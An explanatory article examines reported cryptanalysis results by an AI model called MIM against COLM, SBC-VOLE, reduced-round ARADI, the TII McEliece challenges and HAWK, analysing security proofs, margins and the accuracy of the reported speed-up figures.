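In the authenticity game, the attacker may request genuine ciphertexts of messages it chooses, and wins by producing a new ciphertext that the receiver accepts. Each request is called an encryption query. In practice, an attacker might make one by emailing a file to someone whose backup program encrypts everything it stores.

For schemes like COLM, the proven limit on the attacker's chance of winning is roughly σ²/2^128, where σ is the total number of blocks in the queries. Two one-megabyte messages contain 2^17 blocks in total, so the limit is about 2^−94, or one in 2 × 10^28. A forgery that works after two queries therefore contradicts the authenticity claim.

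Faisal does not say whether the two queries use the same nonce. This would decide whether an attack on AES-GCM counted as a break, because AES-GCM has no security guarantee once a nonce repeats. COLM's security claim covers both repeated and unique nonces, so the claim is false either way. If the attack needs a repeated nonce, a system that never repeats one is still safe from it, although COLM then offers no more protection than a faster scheme would. If the attack works with unique nonces, COLM fails at basic authenticated encryption.

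Earlier forgeries on COLM required the attacker to have more access. A receiver is supposed to check the tag before using any decrypted data, but a device with too little memory to hold a long message may pass on the data before the check is complete. *Understanding RUP Integrity of COLM*, which COLM co-designer Mridul Nandi co-wrote while the scheme was still a CAESAR candidate, examined what happens if an attacker sees this unverified plaintext. It gave a forgery that works when nonces repeat, whatever mixing step the scheme uses. Withholding the data until the tag has been checked prevents this forgery, but it doesn't stop an attacker who needs only encryption queries.

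The harm from a forgery also depends on how much the attacker controls its content. *Plaintext recovery and tag guessing attacks on authenticated encryption algorithm COLM* distinguishes universal forgery, in which the attacker can in effect encrypt any message without the key, from finding the valid tag for one given ciphertext. A forged ciphertext that decrypts to random-looking bytes would probably crash a payment system rather than move money, but a program that logs raw sensor readings might store them. Faisal's description, forged "authenticated ciphertexts", fits either kind of forgery.

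### SBC-VOLE and the problem behind its keys

SBC-VOLE is a post-quantum signature scheme by Janik Huth and Antoine Joux of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. SBC stands for subfield bilinear collision, the mathematical problem that protects the secret key. Huth and Joux introduced the problem, together with an earlier signature scheme, in *MPC in the head using the subfield bilinear collision problem* (CRYPTO 2024).

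In their conference slides, Huth and Joux define the problem with three parameters, q, k and n. It is easiest to picture when q is 2. There are then two public lists, u and v, each containing n strings of k bits. The secret is a pair of different selections, x and y, each of which picks out some of the n positions. Write u·x for the result of adding the strings in u that x picks out, bit by bit and without carrying. The selections are a solution if

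(u·x)(v·y) = (u·y)(v·x).

The multiplication takes place in a finite field, a number system with 2^k elements that allows division by anything except zero. Dividing both sides by (v·x)(v·y) shows that x and y must give the same value of (u·x)/(v·x), hence the word "collision". The entries of x and y must come from the "subfield", a smaller number system that here contains just 0 and 1. The problem would be easy without that restriction.

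The definition implies minimum sizes for the parameters. There are 2^n possible selections, and anyone who computes the quotient for all of them will find a match, so 128-bit security requires n to be at least about 128. The quotients are k bits long, and k must be at least about 256, just as a hash function needs 256-bit values to resist collisions at that level. Both figures assume that no attack does better than a generic search. If an attacker can exploit structure in the equation, the parameters must be larger.

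To sign a message, the key's owner proves that they know x and y without revealing them. In the 2024 scheme, the signer's computer simulates a calculation among several imaginary participants, each of whom holds a fragment of the secret. The signer commits to what every participant did, then reveals the records of all but one. A hash that covers the message determines whose record stays hidden, so a forger cannot prepare for the choice. Each signature repeats the procedure enough times to make the chance of a successful forgery negligible.

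Huth and Joux (2025), in *VOLE-in-the-Head Signatures from Subfield Bilinear Collisions*, kept the problem but replaced this method with one based on vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), which makes signatures smaller and faster to compute. They also added a "correlated GGM forest", which links the GGM trees used in different rounds of the same signature. A GGM tree expands one short random seed into many random-looking values and lets the signer compactly reveal all but one of them. Huth and Joux did not mention the forest in the abstract of their 2024 preprint, so it may have had less outside scrutiny than the rest of the design.

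As with ROLLO-I, the attacker needs only an equivalent key, so any solution to the equation is enough. For q = 2, combining x and y gives five more solutions. MiniMax describes its attacks on peer-reviewed schemes as efficient, and TechNode refers to practical attacks on signature schemes. Faisal reports the key recovery without giving a running time or parameter set, or saying whether the attack needs signatures as well as the public key.

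### How a scheme with a security proof can fail

A security proof shows only that anyone who could win a specified game could also solve a specified hard problem with little more work. For COLM, the problem is distinguishing AES under an unknown key from a random reordering of all possible blocks. For SBC-VOLE, it is finding x and y, and the proof also relies on some standard assumptions about hash functions. A working attack can mean that the proof contains an error, but a scheme can also be insecure even if its proof is correct.

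The problem that a scheme assumes is hard may turn out to be easy. Cryptographers introduced quasi-abelian syndrome decoding at CRYPTO 2023 as a basis for protocols in which several parties compute on private data, and an efficient protocol called F4OLEage followed at ASIACRYPT 2024. *Practical Cryptanalysis of Pseudorandom Correlation Generators Based on Quasi-abelian Syndrome Decoding* (Bouillaguet, Delaplace and colleagues, 2025) then presented efficient algorithms for the underlying decoding problem. The timetable was similar for the subfield bilinear collision problem, which appeared in 2024 and was followed by an efficient signature scheme in 2025 and MIM's attack in 2026. Designers like new problems because they permit shorter keys or faster protocols, but few people have tried to solve them.

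A problem can be hard in general but feasible to solve at the sizes a scheme's designers chose, as happened with ROLLO. The designers can then enlarge the parameters, which makes the scheme somewhat slower and larger. The team behind a public-key encryption scheme at ASIACRYPT 2025 did this in March 2026 after other researchers published an attack. Larger parameters don't help if somebody finds a method that stays fast as the problem grows.

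The game can also leave out a property that matters to users. Menda, Len and colleagues showed in *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks* that one ciphertext can decrypt successfully under two different keys, nonces or sets of accompanying data in CCM, EAX and SIV, three well-known encryption modes. The existing proofs for these modes are still correct, because the usual games for secrecy and authenticity do not cover this possibility. Most proofs also leave out physical access. FAEST, another VOLE-based signature scheme, bases its security on AES, but researchers recovered its full secret key from a single signature with probability above 0.87 by measuring and disturbing the chip that ran it.

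Many recent cryptographic failures have come from flaws in how a scheme was built around a hard problem, while the problem itself remained unbroken. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published schemes and report eight that fail at parameters or claims stated by their designers. One is a commitment scheme, which should fix a hidden message so that it can't be changed later, but its commitments can be opened to any message. Another is a voting protocol that no longer lets voters under pressure hide how they voted. The paper places each failure "one level above the assumption it rests on". These eight cases don't show how often published schemes fail, but they do show that a scheme based on a hard problem can still be insecure.

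### The forgery on OCB2

Errors in a security proof can go unnoticed for a long time, even in a standard. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2, a fast authenticated encryption mode, with a security proof in 2004, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standardized it in 2009. Cryptographers studied it extensively and generally believed it was secure.

In 2018 two researchers at the Japanese company NEC showed that an attacker could forge an OCB2 message after a single encryption query, as long as the attacker knew nearly all of the text in that query. With more queries, the attacker could forge a message of their choosing. The researchers confirmed the attacks on OCB2's reference code. They found no flaw in AES, and the attacks did not affect OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2.

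The researchers initially reported that OCB2 still kept messages secret. Within weeks, other cryptographers showed that an attacker who could get altered ciphertexts decrypted could also recover plaintexts. A loss of authenticity commonly leads to a loss of secrecy in this way, because once a receiver accepts forged ciphertexts, its responses can reveal something about genuine ones.

The cause was an error in OCB2's security argument. OCB2 uses AES through an intermediate component whose own security proof holds only under certain restrictions on how a scheme uses it, and OCB2 does not always respect them. Nobody noticed this for fourteen years. The analysts found a repair and proved it secure, but ISO removed OCB2 from the next edition of the standard instead of correcting it. OCB3 was already available and is the version in CAESAR's portfolio.

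### What probably went wrong in COLM and SBC-VOLE

The COLM forgery takes only two queries, which narrows down the possible causes. If the proof were correct and covered MIM's attack, the forgery would distinguish AES from a random permutation with very little data. That would be a serious weakness in AES, and MiniMax says that its findings do not affect AES. Parameters set slightly too low cannot explain the result, because two queries of ordinary length are nowhere near 2^64 blocks. The remaining explanations are an error in the proof, as with OCB2, or a part of the full specification that the proof did not cover. A bug in one program could also produce a forgery, but MiniMax lists its findings about faulty code separately.

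The flaw in SBC-VOLE is harder to identify. If MIM worked from the public key alone, it solved the subfield bilinear collision problem at the sizes it attacked. In that case, either Huth and Joux chose parameters that were too small or the problem is easy at any practical size. If MIM needed signatures, the signatures leak information about the secret, and the fault is probably in the proof system that produces them, possibly in the new forest of trees.

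Earlier independent work gives some reason to suspect a weakness in the problem itself. A few months before MiniMax's release, Briaud and Neveu (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of the Subfield Bilinear Collision Problem*, improved on the designers' analysis of possible attacks. They also found a link to rank decoding, the problem behind LOCKER and ROLLO-I. They regard the link as support for the problem's theoretical hardness, but it also makes more of the known attacks on rank decoding relevant. MIM's improvements in rank decoding may well have carried over to SBC-VOLE, though the link alone does not establish this.

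The cause determines which other schemes are at risk. *Ring Signatures Based on Subfield Bilinear Collision Problem via MPC-in-the-Head* (2026), published in August, proposes a way for a group member to sign without revealing which member signed. Its signatures are unforgeable only if the collision problem is hard, so a general attack on the problem would break this scheme too. FAEST would be unaffected because it does not use the problem. If the flaw is in the correlated forest, the ring signature could remain secure, but any scheme that had adopted the forest would need checking. Huth and Joux present the forest as a generic method that other designers can use.

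### Consequences for users and designers

COLM was a winner of the CAESAR competition but never became a widely used internet standard. The competition's committee could recommend schemes but not standardise them. TLS 1.3, which protects most web traffic, was published with cipher suites based on AES-GCM, AES-CCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305. NIST based its 2025 standard for small devices on Ascon, another CAESAR winner.

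Developers who chose COLM probably wanted its protection against repeated nonces, which makes the loss of authenticity especially serious for them. They could switch to Deoxys-II, the committee's first choice for the same purpose, which has a different design. AES-GCM-SIV also tolerates repeated nonces and has a public specification from the Internet Research Task Force. Until they switch, it would be unsafe to treat a valid COLM tag as proof of who sent a message. The reported forgery alone does not expose messages an eavesdropper has already recorded. After what happened with OCB2, however, it would be unwise to assume that COLM still protects confidentiality against an attacker who can submit forged ciphertexts.

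If the error in COLM is as narrow as the one in OCB2, COLM's designers may be able to correct it with a small change. The corrected scheme would need a new proof and a new review, and it would probably be incompatible with existing COLM software. According to Faisal, MiniMax notified the designers of the affected schemes before it published.

SBC-VOLE is much newer than COLM, and its public software is research code. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, which runs ASIACRYPT, published the code on 31 December 2025 with a "Functional" badge. The badge means that reviewers could run the software and that it did what the paper described. It does not certify that the scheme is secure.

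Changing keys will not restore trust in signatures already made with SBC-VOLE. An attacker who has recovered a key can sign a document today and date it to last year, and the signature will look exactly like an authentic one. Old signatures remain convincing only if independent evidence, such as a trusted timestamp, shows that they existed before the attack.

The best outcome for Huth and Joux would be that MIM's attack works only at the published parameter sizes. They could then choose larger parameters, but this would mean larger signatures and slower signing. Since the 2025 paper's main contribution was to make signatures smaller and faster, the repaired scheme might have little advantage over rivals such as FAEST, which relies on the much more thoroughly studied AES.

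## Key recovery on a shortened version of ARADI

MIM broke COLM and SBC-VOLE in full, but attacked only a shortened version of the block cipher ARADI. The full cipher has sixteen rounds. According to 雷峰网 (Leiphone), the model recovers the complete key of an eight-round version in as little as 2.4 seconds on one core, and set theoretical records for nine to twelve rounds. Other cryptographers had already reached fourteen rounds in theory. MIM's advance is therefore in reducing the computation needed to attack eight rounds, and attacking the full cipher is still impractical.

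### A fast cipher for computer memory

Greene, Motley and Weeks of the US National Security Agency published ARADI in August 2024. Their paper, *ARADI and LLAMA*, explains that a manufacturer can shield a processor against tampering but not the memory chips beside it, so someone with physical access may be able to read keys and other secrets from those chips. Their remedy is to encrypt whatever the processor writes to memory, under a key that stays inside the protected area.

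A cipher for this purpose needs low latency, a short delay between receiving a block and returning the result, because the processor waits for its data. In one set of hardware figures, ARADI takes 10.6 to 17.9 nanoseconds, depending on the circuit's layout, compared with 59 for a commercial AES design. ARADI encrypts 128-bit blocks under a 256-bit key. The same paper introduces LLAMA, a set of rules for applying the cipher to longer data and detecting changes to that data.

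Greene and colleagues explain their choices about speed in some detail. For example, they put more work into each round so that the cipher would need fewer. They also state that ARADI's small substitution table has the best statistical properties possible for its size. They say much less about the constants in the step that spreads each change across the block, which came from "a limited search over the possible values", and they don't specify what the search was looking for. Their description of the cipher also doesn't explain why sixteen rounds should be enough.

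In *CLAASPing ARADI*, the first independent study of the cipher, Bellini, Formenti and colleagues described the designers' security analysis as minimal. Designers of academic ciphers normally publish the attacks they considered and how many rounds each one reached. ARADI's designers did not, so other cryptographers had to work out the cipher's limits themselves.

The designers stated two assumptions about how people would use the cipher. They expected a system to change its key often, "say once per day", which limits how much data an attacker can collect under one key. They also had no significant concern about related-key attacks, in which the attacker sees data encrypted under several keys that differ in a known way. They thought this unlikely when a device generates and stores its own keys.

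### What the security margin measures

Nobody knows how to prove from first principles that a practical block cipher is secure. Analysts gain confidence in a cipher when serious attempts to break it fail, and they use shortened versions to measure how many rounds those attempts can break. The security margin is the difference in rounds between the full cipher and the longest version that anyone can attack. If the best attack on ARADI reaches twelve rounds, the margin is four of the cipher's sixteen rounds.

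By convention, theoretical attacks count towards this measure, even one that takes 2^250 steps against ARADI's 256-bit key. The margin can therefore become very small while users' data remains safe.

As with AES, the cost of attacking ARADI rises abruptly from one round to the next. Bellini, Rachidi and colleagues, in *Mind the Composition of Toffoli Gates*, measured this for distinguishers, which are tests that tell a cipher's output from random data. A distinguisher does not reveal the key, but it is often the first step towards an attack that does. Their best results in October 2024 required this much data:

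| Rounds of ARADI | Blocks of data required |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 2^84 |
| 7 | 2^113 |
| 8 | 2^124 |

Anyone can produce 65,536 blocks in a fraction of a second. But an attacker could not collect the 2^84 blocks needed for six rounds if the key changes daily. At the highest throughput in the designers' hardware tests, about 114 gigabits per second, ARADI would encrypt about 2^46 blocks (1.2 petabytes) in a day. Reaching 2^84 at that rate would take more than 600 million years.

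AES-128 still has a security margin of three rounds out of ten. Researchers used an AI model to improve the seven-round attack, according to *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), but did not extend it to an eighth round. AES has been under scrutiny for more than twenty-five years, compared with a little over two for ARADI.

### Published attacks before MIM

Analysts reduced ARADI's security margin to two rounds in fourteen months. Bellini and colleagues included a ten-round key recovery in their October 2024 paper as a side result. It required 2^124 blocks of data and 2^177 steps. *Improved Key-recovery Attacks on ARADI* (Dunkelman and Ghosh, 2025) reached twelve rounds the following July, and a January 2026 revision reduced the computation further.

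Two more papers appeared in October 2025, within about a week of each other. Ghosh, Michel and Naya-Plasencia (2025) attacked fourteen rounds in *Differential-MITM Attack on 14-round ARADI*. Mandal, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Differential Cryptanalysis of ARADI*, corrected mistakes in an earlier eleven-round attack and extended it to twelve. The fourteen-round attack had already reduced the remaining margin to two rounds, although Mandal, Mondal and colleagues gave it as "only 4 rounds".

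| Date | Analysts | Rounds reached, of 16 | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Bellini and colleagues, first study | 9 | Distinguisher |
| October 2024 | Bellini and colleagues, second study | 10 | Key recovery |
| January 2025 | Hu and Jiao | 16 | Key recovery with related keys |
| July 2025 | Dunkelman and Ghosh | 12 | Key recovery |
| October 2025 | Ghosh and colleagues | 14 | Key recovery |
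| October 2025 | Mandal and colleagues | 12 | Key recovery |

The sixteen-round attack is the least worrying of the key recoveries, although Hu and Jiao call the cipher "completely broken" in *Pre-sieve, Partial-guess, and Accurate estimation*. Their attack requires four related keys, 2^130 blocks of data, 2^254.81 steps and 2^252.14 units of memory. A 128-bit block has only 2^128 possible values, so the data amounts to every possible block under all four keys. Anyone with that data could already decrypt any message under those keys by looking it up.

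It is also doubtful that the attack saves computation. It takes a little less than half as many steps as trying all 2^256 keys. But with the same four related keys, an exhaustive search needs only about 2^254 trials, slightly fewer than the attack, because each trial can test a candidate against all four at once. The result is a reason not to use ARADI in systems where related keys can arise, but it is far from a break in the setting its designers had in mind.

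Some other findings concern the design itself and would apply to any number of rounds. The second study by Bellini and colleagues found a structural flaw that extends certain distinguishers by one round without requiring more data. They tried changing the mixing step and reordering the operations inside each round, but neither removed the flaw. To remove it, the designers would have to replace the nonlinear part of the cipher, which includes the substitution table. Dunkelman and Ghosh separately found that the mixing step spreads changes across the block too slowly.

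### From five rounds to eight

雷峰网 writes that researchers worldwide had broken at most five rounds of ARADI before MIM. This makes sense only for practical attacks, since attacks of all kinds had already reached 14 rounds. The published data requirements fit that reading, as the best distinguishers in the October 2024 study needed 65,536 blocks at five rounds and 2^84 at six. TechNode also describes MIM's results on ARADI as practical attacks on reduced-round versions.

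The same qualification applies to MiniMax's claim that it extended "the highest number of attacked rounds on a recent block cipher", because neither eight nor twelve rounds is a record for ARADI if theoretical attacks count.

The eight-round result is nevertheless a large improvement. A core running at three billion cycles a second completes about 7.2 billion cycles in 2.4 seconds, so it could examine at most about 2^33 blocks, even if it read a new one every cycle. The best eight-round distinguisher in the October 2024 study needed 2^124 blocks, at least 2^91 times as many, and would not have revealed the key. This comparison assumes the reported time includes reading the data.

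Changing the key every day would give an eight-round version little protection, because the fast hardware described earlier would encrypt 2^33 blocks, enough for the attack, in under ten seconds. 雷峰网 does not say whether the attack works with any data the attacker happens to know or requires the encryption of specially chosen blocks. Chosen blocks would be harder to obtain in memory encryption. LLAMA applies ARADI to a nonce and a counter and uses the result to mask the data, so an attacker who controls what a program writes to memory still cannot freely choose the cipher's inputs.

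The records for nine to twelve rounds must be for attacks that need fewer resources, because earlier attacks had already reached those lengths. 雷峰网 gives no time or data figures for them. For comparison, the October 2024 attack on ten rounds needed 2^124 blocks and 2^177 steps, though later work may have improved on it. An attack that needed far less computation but still used nearly every possible block would matter much less to users than one that needed only a day's worth of data.

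### How safe the full cipher is

The fourteen-round attack leaves ARADI with a margin of at most two rounds, and MIM's results do not reduce that margin. By the conventional measure, this is small for such a new cipher, particularly one whose designers have not explained how they chose the number of rounds.

The practical margin is much wider. MIM's fast attack covers eight of ARADI's sixteen rounds, about the same proportion as the five-round attack on AES-128 that finishes almost immediately. The data requirements in the October 2024 study show how quickly an attack can become impossible as rounds are added. However, analysts often build longer attacks from shorter ones, so a much faster eight-round attack gives them a better starting point. MIM's own theoretical results stop at twelve rounds, which suggests that extending the attack is not straightforward.

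Whether ARADI is broken depends on whether an attack on all sixteen rounds beats the security that users expect from a 256-bit key under realistic conditions. An eight-round attack cannot settle that question, however fast it is. A cryptographer interviewed by 雷峰网 said it was too early to judge whether ARADI was thoroughly broken, because the designers had not published their criteria. The missing criteria make the cipher harder to trust, but they are not needed to decide whether it is broken.

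*Side-Channel Attack on ARADI in Non-Profiling Scenarios* (2025) presents the first side-channel attacks on the cipher. Side-channel attacks exploit information that hardware leaks as it runs, such as variations in its power consumption, and engineers can counter them with protected circuits. Memory encryption is meant for situations in which somebody may have physical access to the machine, and for a device in an attacker's hands, these attacks may be a greater concern than the number of rounds.

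### What designers and users could ask for next

The NSA's researchers could help most by publishing why they chose sixteen rounds, what criteria guided their search for constants, and which attacks they tried. They could also state a precise security claim, with a limit on how much data is encrypted under one key. Analysts could then judge whether an attack that needs 2^124 blocks contradicts the designers' claims.

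More rounds would restore some of the margin with a modest increase in delay. ARADI's fastest hardware version takes 10.6 nanoseconds for sixteen rounds. If the delay grows in proportion, twenty rounds would take a little over 13 nanoseconds, still less than a quarter of the time for the AES design in the same comparison. The extra rounds would not remove the structural flaw that Bellini and colleagues found, so a new version might also need a different nonlinear layer. Either change would produce a different cipher that analysts would have to study afresh.

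Someone choosing a cipher for a new memory controller has little reason to choose ARADI until these questions are answered. AES is slower but far better understood, and cryptographers have proposed other low-latency ciphers, including PRINCEv2 and QARMAv2. Anyone experimenting with ARADI should keep all sixteen rounds, generate keys independently and change them at least as often as the designers suggest.

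Users of LLAMA should also check which version they have. According to Bellini and colleagues, cryptographers found that nonces of varying length could compromise the secrecy and integrity of the data, and the designers acknowledged the problem in an updated paper. The specification now requires a single nonce length for the lifetime of a key. Software based on the earlier version needs this correction regardless of how many rounds of ARADI it uses.

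## McEliece challenges solved for the first time, and a faster HAWK key recovery

MIM recovered private keys for versions of McEliece much smaller than anyone would use. These versions come from public challenges that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, set in 2023. TechNode reports that MIM recovered 94 keys, 55 of them for instances without a published solution. Unlike most of the release's targets, McEliece protects real traffic, and cryptographers had spent the preceding months arguing over how safe it still was. MIM also recovered a key for HAWK, a signature scheme whose designers had withdrawn it in July.

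### How McEliece encryption works

The secret in McEliece's scheme is a binary Goppa code. To make a key, the owner picks a list of n different elements from a finite field with 2^m elements, and a polynomial of degree t that has no factors. These define the code and let the owner quickly correct up to t errors. The owner then scrambles the code's description into what looks like a random table of bits and publishes it.

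In the variant that TII and most modern designs use, a message is a string of n bits with exactly t ones. The sender combines the message with the public table to get a ciphertext of m × t bits. With n = 3,488, t = 64 and m = 12, the ciphertext is only 96 bytes, but the public key is 261,120 bytes.

Key recovery here means finding the list and the polynomial from the public table. Message recovery means finding one message from its ciphertext, without the key. The best methods for message recovery ignore the hidden structure and treat the code as random. They have always needed far less computation than key recovery at realistic sizes, so designers choose n and t to resist them.

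Classic McEliece is a KEM that closely follows the 1978 scheme. It reached the fourth round of NIST's post-quantum competition, but in March 2025 NIST chose HQC, another code-based KEM, because Classic McEliece has large public keys and few organisations had shown interest in deploying it. NIST did not question its security, according to Ivezic (2026) in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding*. The International Organization for Standardization added it to a standard in June 2026. The VPN provider Mullvad has combined it with ML-KEM by default in its desktop software since January 2025.

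### The TII challenges and the count of solved keys

TII wanted to draw attention to key recovery, which researchers had neglected because message recovery was so much cheaper. The Technology Innovation Institute's *The TII McEliece Challenges* offered $75,000 in four tracks:

| Track | Task | Stated difficulty in bits | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | New theory of key recovery | – | $10,000 |
| 1B | Recover private keys | 22–255 | $10,000 |
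| 2A | Recover messages | 34–74 | $15,000 |
| 2B | Recover messages | 75–90 | $40,000 |

Entries closed in May 2024. Lorenz Panny of the Technical University of Munich won Track 1B by recovering the key for the instance labelled 83, as TII announced in *TII McEliece Encryption Challenges Winners Announced*. His brute-force search took the equivalent of 1,471 days on one processor core. Rocco Mora won the theory prize for a way to tell some McEliece public keys from random data.

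In April 2026 the leaderboard for Track 1B listed 206 instances, and only 19 had been solved. Panny's was still the hardest. In the other eighteen, the secret polynomial had degree 2 or 3.

MIM's 94 keys cover a little under half of the track. If 55 were new, the other 39 already had published solutions, about twice as many as were listed on the leaderboard in April. The unlisted solutions probably come from 2026 research papers, because several of those papers tested new attacks on TII's instances. The reported total of 41 instances solved before MIM is consistent with these figures, since MIM may not have repeated them all, but it cannot be confirmed from the leaderboard.

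All 94 results are recovered private keys. TechNode, Faisal and 雷峰网 (Leiphone) mention no solved instance from the message-recovery tracks, which test the problem that sets the minimum size of real McEliece keys.

### Where the factor of 43,400 comes from

MiniMax claims speed-ups of "hundreds to tens of thousands of times" over the best earlier solvers. Most headlines used the largest figure, a 43,400-fold speed-up on the McEliece challenges. Faisal gives the same figure and reports that MIM took 1.8 to 5.36 seconds on a 64-core server, compared with 9.2 hours for the previous best solver.

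Those times do not give a speed-up of 43,400 times. The earlier solver's 9.2 hours is 33,120 seconds, so MIM was about 18,400 times faster at its fastest, 1.8 seconds, and about 6,200 times faster at its slowest. For the 43,400 figure to be right, either MIM must have finished in 0.76 seconds, or the earlier solver must have taken 21.7 hours to MIM's 1.8 seconds.

The longest running time published for a TII key recovery in the June 2026 literature is 64,000 seconds, for the instance labelled 248. Dividing that by 1.8 seconds gives a factor of about 35,600, which does not match the headline either. MiniMax most likely compared many instances separately, and the largest ratio and the 9.2-hour record probably belong to different ones. None of the three news reports names the instance behind the headline. Until someone identifies it, 18,400 is the largest speed-up that the two reported times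 support.

The news reports also differ on who held the 9.2-hour record. Faisal says Anthropic set it on a cluster with several graphics processors, whereas 雷峰网 calls it the best result published at a leading cryptography conference. These accounts could both be true if Anthropic's solver appeared in a conference paper, but neither report mentions such a paper. TechNode refers only to "existing implementations". It is therefore unclear who held the record, and the popular description of MIM as 43,400 times faster than Anthropic's cluster is doubtful in both the figure and the attribution to Anthropic.

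The comparison is between whole systems, each with its own hardware and software. 雷峰网 attributes MIM's speed partly to mathematics that shrinks the problem and partly to code tuned for modern processors. Tuning can make an attack hundreds of times faster, but that speedup stays roughly constant as the key grows, while the work increases enormously. A 43,400-fold speedup is equivalent to about 15 bits, so if it applied to an attack that took 2^298 steps, the attack would still take about 2^283.

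### What TII's security labels measure

A label of 252 bits suggests a problem harder than breaking AES-128, and it is natural to conclude that an AI model which solves it could also break deployed McEliece keys. The sizes give a different impression:

| Instance | n | t | Code rate | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TII, labelled 248 | 482 | 7 | 87% | Key recovered by June 2026 |
| TII, labelled 252 | 1,008 | 11 | 89% | Key recovered by August 2026 |
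| Largest broken scaled-down challenge outside TII | 1,409 | 26 | about 80% | Broken |
| Smallest Classic McEliece set | 3,488 | 64 | 78% | No practical attack |
| Classic McEliece set with t = 128 | 6,688 | 128 | 75% | No practical attack |

The code rate is the share of each codeword that carries information. For a given public-key size, security against the known message attacks is greatest at a rate near 80 per cent. TII's instances have higher rates because t is unusually small. A small t leaves few possible secret polynomials and makes algebraic attacks much easier. The instance labelled 248 has about 2^60 possible polynomials, compared with about 2^762 for the smallest Classic McEliece parameter set.

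Daniel J. Bernstein, one of Classic McEliece's designers, objected to the labels the day after TII announced the challenges in May 2023. His posts, which the Classic McEliece Team reprinted in its *Notes on recent speculation that a mceliece348864 key-recovery attack* (2026), complain mainly that TII described artificial parameters as scaled-down versions of normal ones and calculated their difficulty from an assumption that the Classic McEliece submission had already questioned.

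The instance labelled 252 illustrates his point. Its finite field has 1,024 elements. There are about 2^106.5 possible polynomials and about 2^115.6 ways to choose the 1,008 field elements that the code uses. Allowing n³ steps, or about 2^29.9, for each guess gives 2^252.05, which matches the figure in TII's file. The label is therefore the number of steps, in bits, needed to try every possible key, and nearly half of those bits come from the choice of field elements. McEliece's original system uses every element of the field, so its security cannot depend on this choice.

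By the same count, the smallest Classic McEliece parameter set would have a label of roughly 3,270 bits, which shows how far an instance's label can exceed its practical security. An attacker can recover a message in about 2^150 operations, so the designers claim far less than 3,270 bits of security.

The difference is even clearer for small instances. On the size labelled 248, the Classic McEliece Team found that an ordinary message-recovery program from 2008 took an average of 0.17 seconds on one core to decrypt a ciphertext. An eavesdropper who wanted a single message at that size did not need MIM or any other key-recovery attack.

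TII conceded in 2023 that its estimates "might not precisely capture the difficulty of these challenges" and added a note to its FAQ describing the instances as scaled down. Bernstein replied that precision was not his concern. He expected algebraic attacks to succeed eventually and feared that people would take them for a problem with McEliece itself. According to the Classic McEliece Team, TII never answered this, and kept both the labels and the statement that the challenges help measure the security of schemes such as Classic McEliece.

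The designers have an obvious interest in the matter, but their arithmetic is right. TII could reply that it openly calls the instances "reduced-size" on its challenge page, warns that the best method for a small instance may not be the best for a large one, and says that message recovery is the easier problem. The labels reasonably record how hard key recovery looked with the simple methods known in 2023. They are not security levels in the sense used for AES or a deployed KEM, and MIM's 55 new solutions do not refute any claim of 200-bit or 250-bit security by Classic McEliece's designers.

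### The 2026 dispute over McEliece key recovery

Several groups had improved key recovery before MIM. In June 2026, four cryptographers published an algebraic attack that they had tested on six TII instances. The run on the instance labelled 248 took 64,000 seconds and more than 700 gigabytes of memory. The cryptographers described their method as the first subexponential attack on McEliece, meaning that the computation it needs grows more slowly than exponentially as the scheme gets larger.

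The Classic McEliece Team answered on 23 June. For the smallest real parameter set, the new paper's own estimates ranged from 2^454 to 2^610 operations just to recognise that a public key was not random. An attacker could instead guess the 256-bit seed from which the software generates each private key, which takes at most 2^256 attempts and is already infeasible. Message recovery takes even less computation, at about 2^150. The team calculated that the new attack on the instance labelled 248 had used about 30 million times as much computation as message recovery, assuming the attack ran on a 72-core machine.

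Recovering a key may be more useful than decrypting one message, because the key decrypts every ciphertext made with it. The team found that this helps only at toy sizes, where decrypting 30 million messages separately might take as much work as finding the key. At real sizes, the key-recovery attack would save work only if someone had used the same key for about 2^250 messages. According to the June paper, the attack did not threaten Classic McEliece for the time being.

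The team's argument held against that paper, but better attacks soon followed. Hemmert (2026), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), presented a different attack in *Key recovery for the McEliece cryptosystem using higher-order vanishing* and used it to break several previously unsolved TII challenges. Ivezic gives estimates of 2^298 to 2^691 operations for this line of work across the five Classic McEliece parameter sets. These attacks are still far from practical, but the estimate for the smallest set is considerably lower than before.

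In August, four cryptographers in India, Israel and the United States announced a much faster way to tell a Classic McEliece public key from a random table. It would take an estimated 2^114 operations for the smallest parameter set and 2^124 for the largest, compared with 2^151 and 2^287 for message recovery. It would also need between 13 and 380 exabytes of storage. The method does not reveal a key or a message, and Classic McEliece's designers never claimed that their public keys look random. Ivezic nevertheless argues that the result removes half of their usual defence. They could previously say that structural attacks take more operations than message recovery and that telling a key from random data contradicts none of their security claims, but now only the second is true.

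The new method solves an easier problem than key recovery, so it does not show that key recovery would take equally little computation. But anyone who chose Classic McEliece because its hidden structure seemed hard to detect now has less reason for confidence. The same four researchers also described a way to decrypt messages, but it relies on unproven assumptions and they consider it far from practical.

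Later that month, *HOVER* (Saarinen, 2026) reported a faster version of Hemmert's approach that recovered keys for five TII instances, including the one labelled 252. Saarinen found no indication that the attack in its present form would threaten Classic McEliece's parameters, and credited a large language model with discovering the main shortcut. MIM was therefore not the first AI model to help recover these keys, although it recovered many more of them.

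*Classic McEliece* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that by 2 October researchers had estimated that key recovery would take less computation than the scheme's claimed security level implies, and the BSI was advising against new deployments. The BSI had for years been one of the scheme's strongest supporters. The website *The McEliece cryptosystem* lists the BSI's recommendations from 2020 onwards. One from 2021 placed Classic McEliece among the "most conservative choices", and another from 2026 still called it suitable for protecting confidential information over the long term. These recommendations covered every parameter set except the smallest.

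If the October estimate is correct, there is a theoretical attack on Classic McEliece, and at least one of its security claims is false. That is much more serious than any solved TII instance. Existing users are still safe for now because no practical attack exists. The BSI's advice makes sense for a scheme whose main attraction was its long record of resisting improved attacks. A government archive that must stay secret for thirty years should not start relying on it while new attacks keep appearing.

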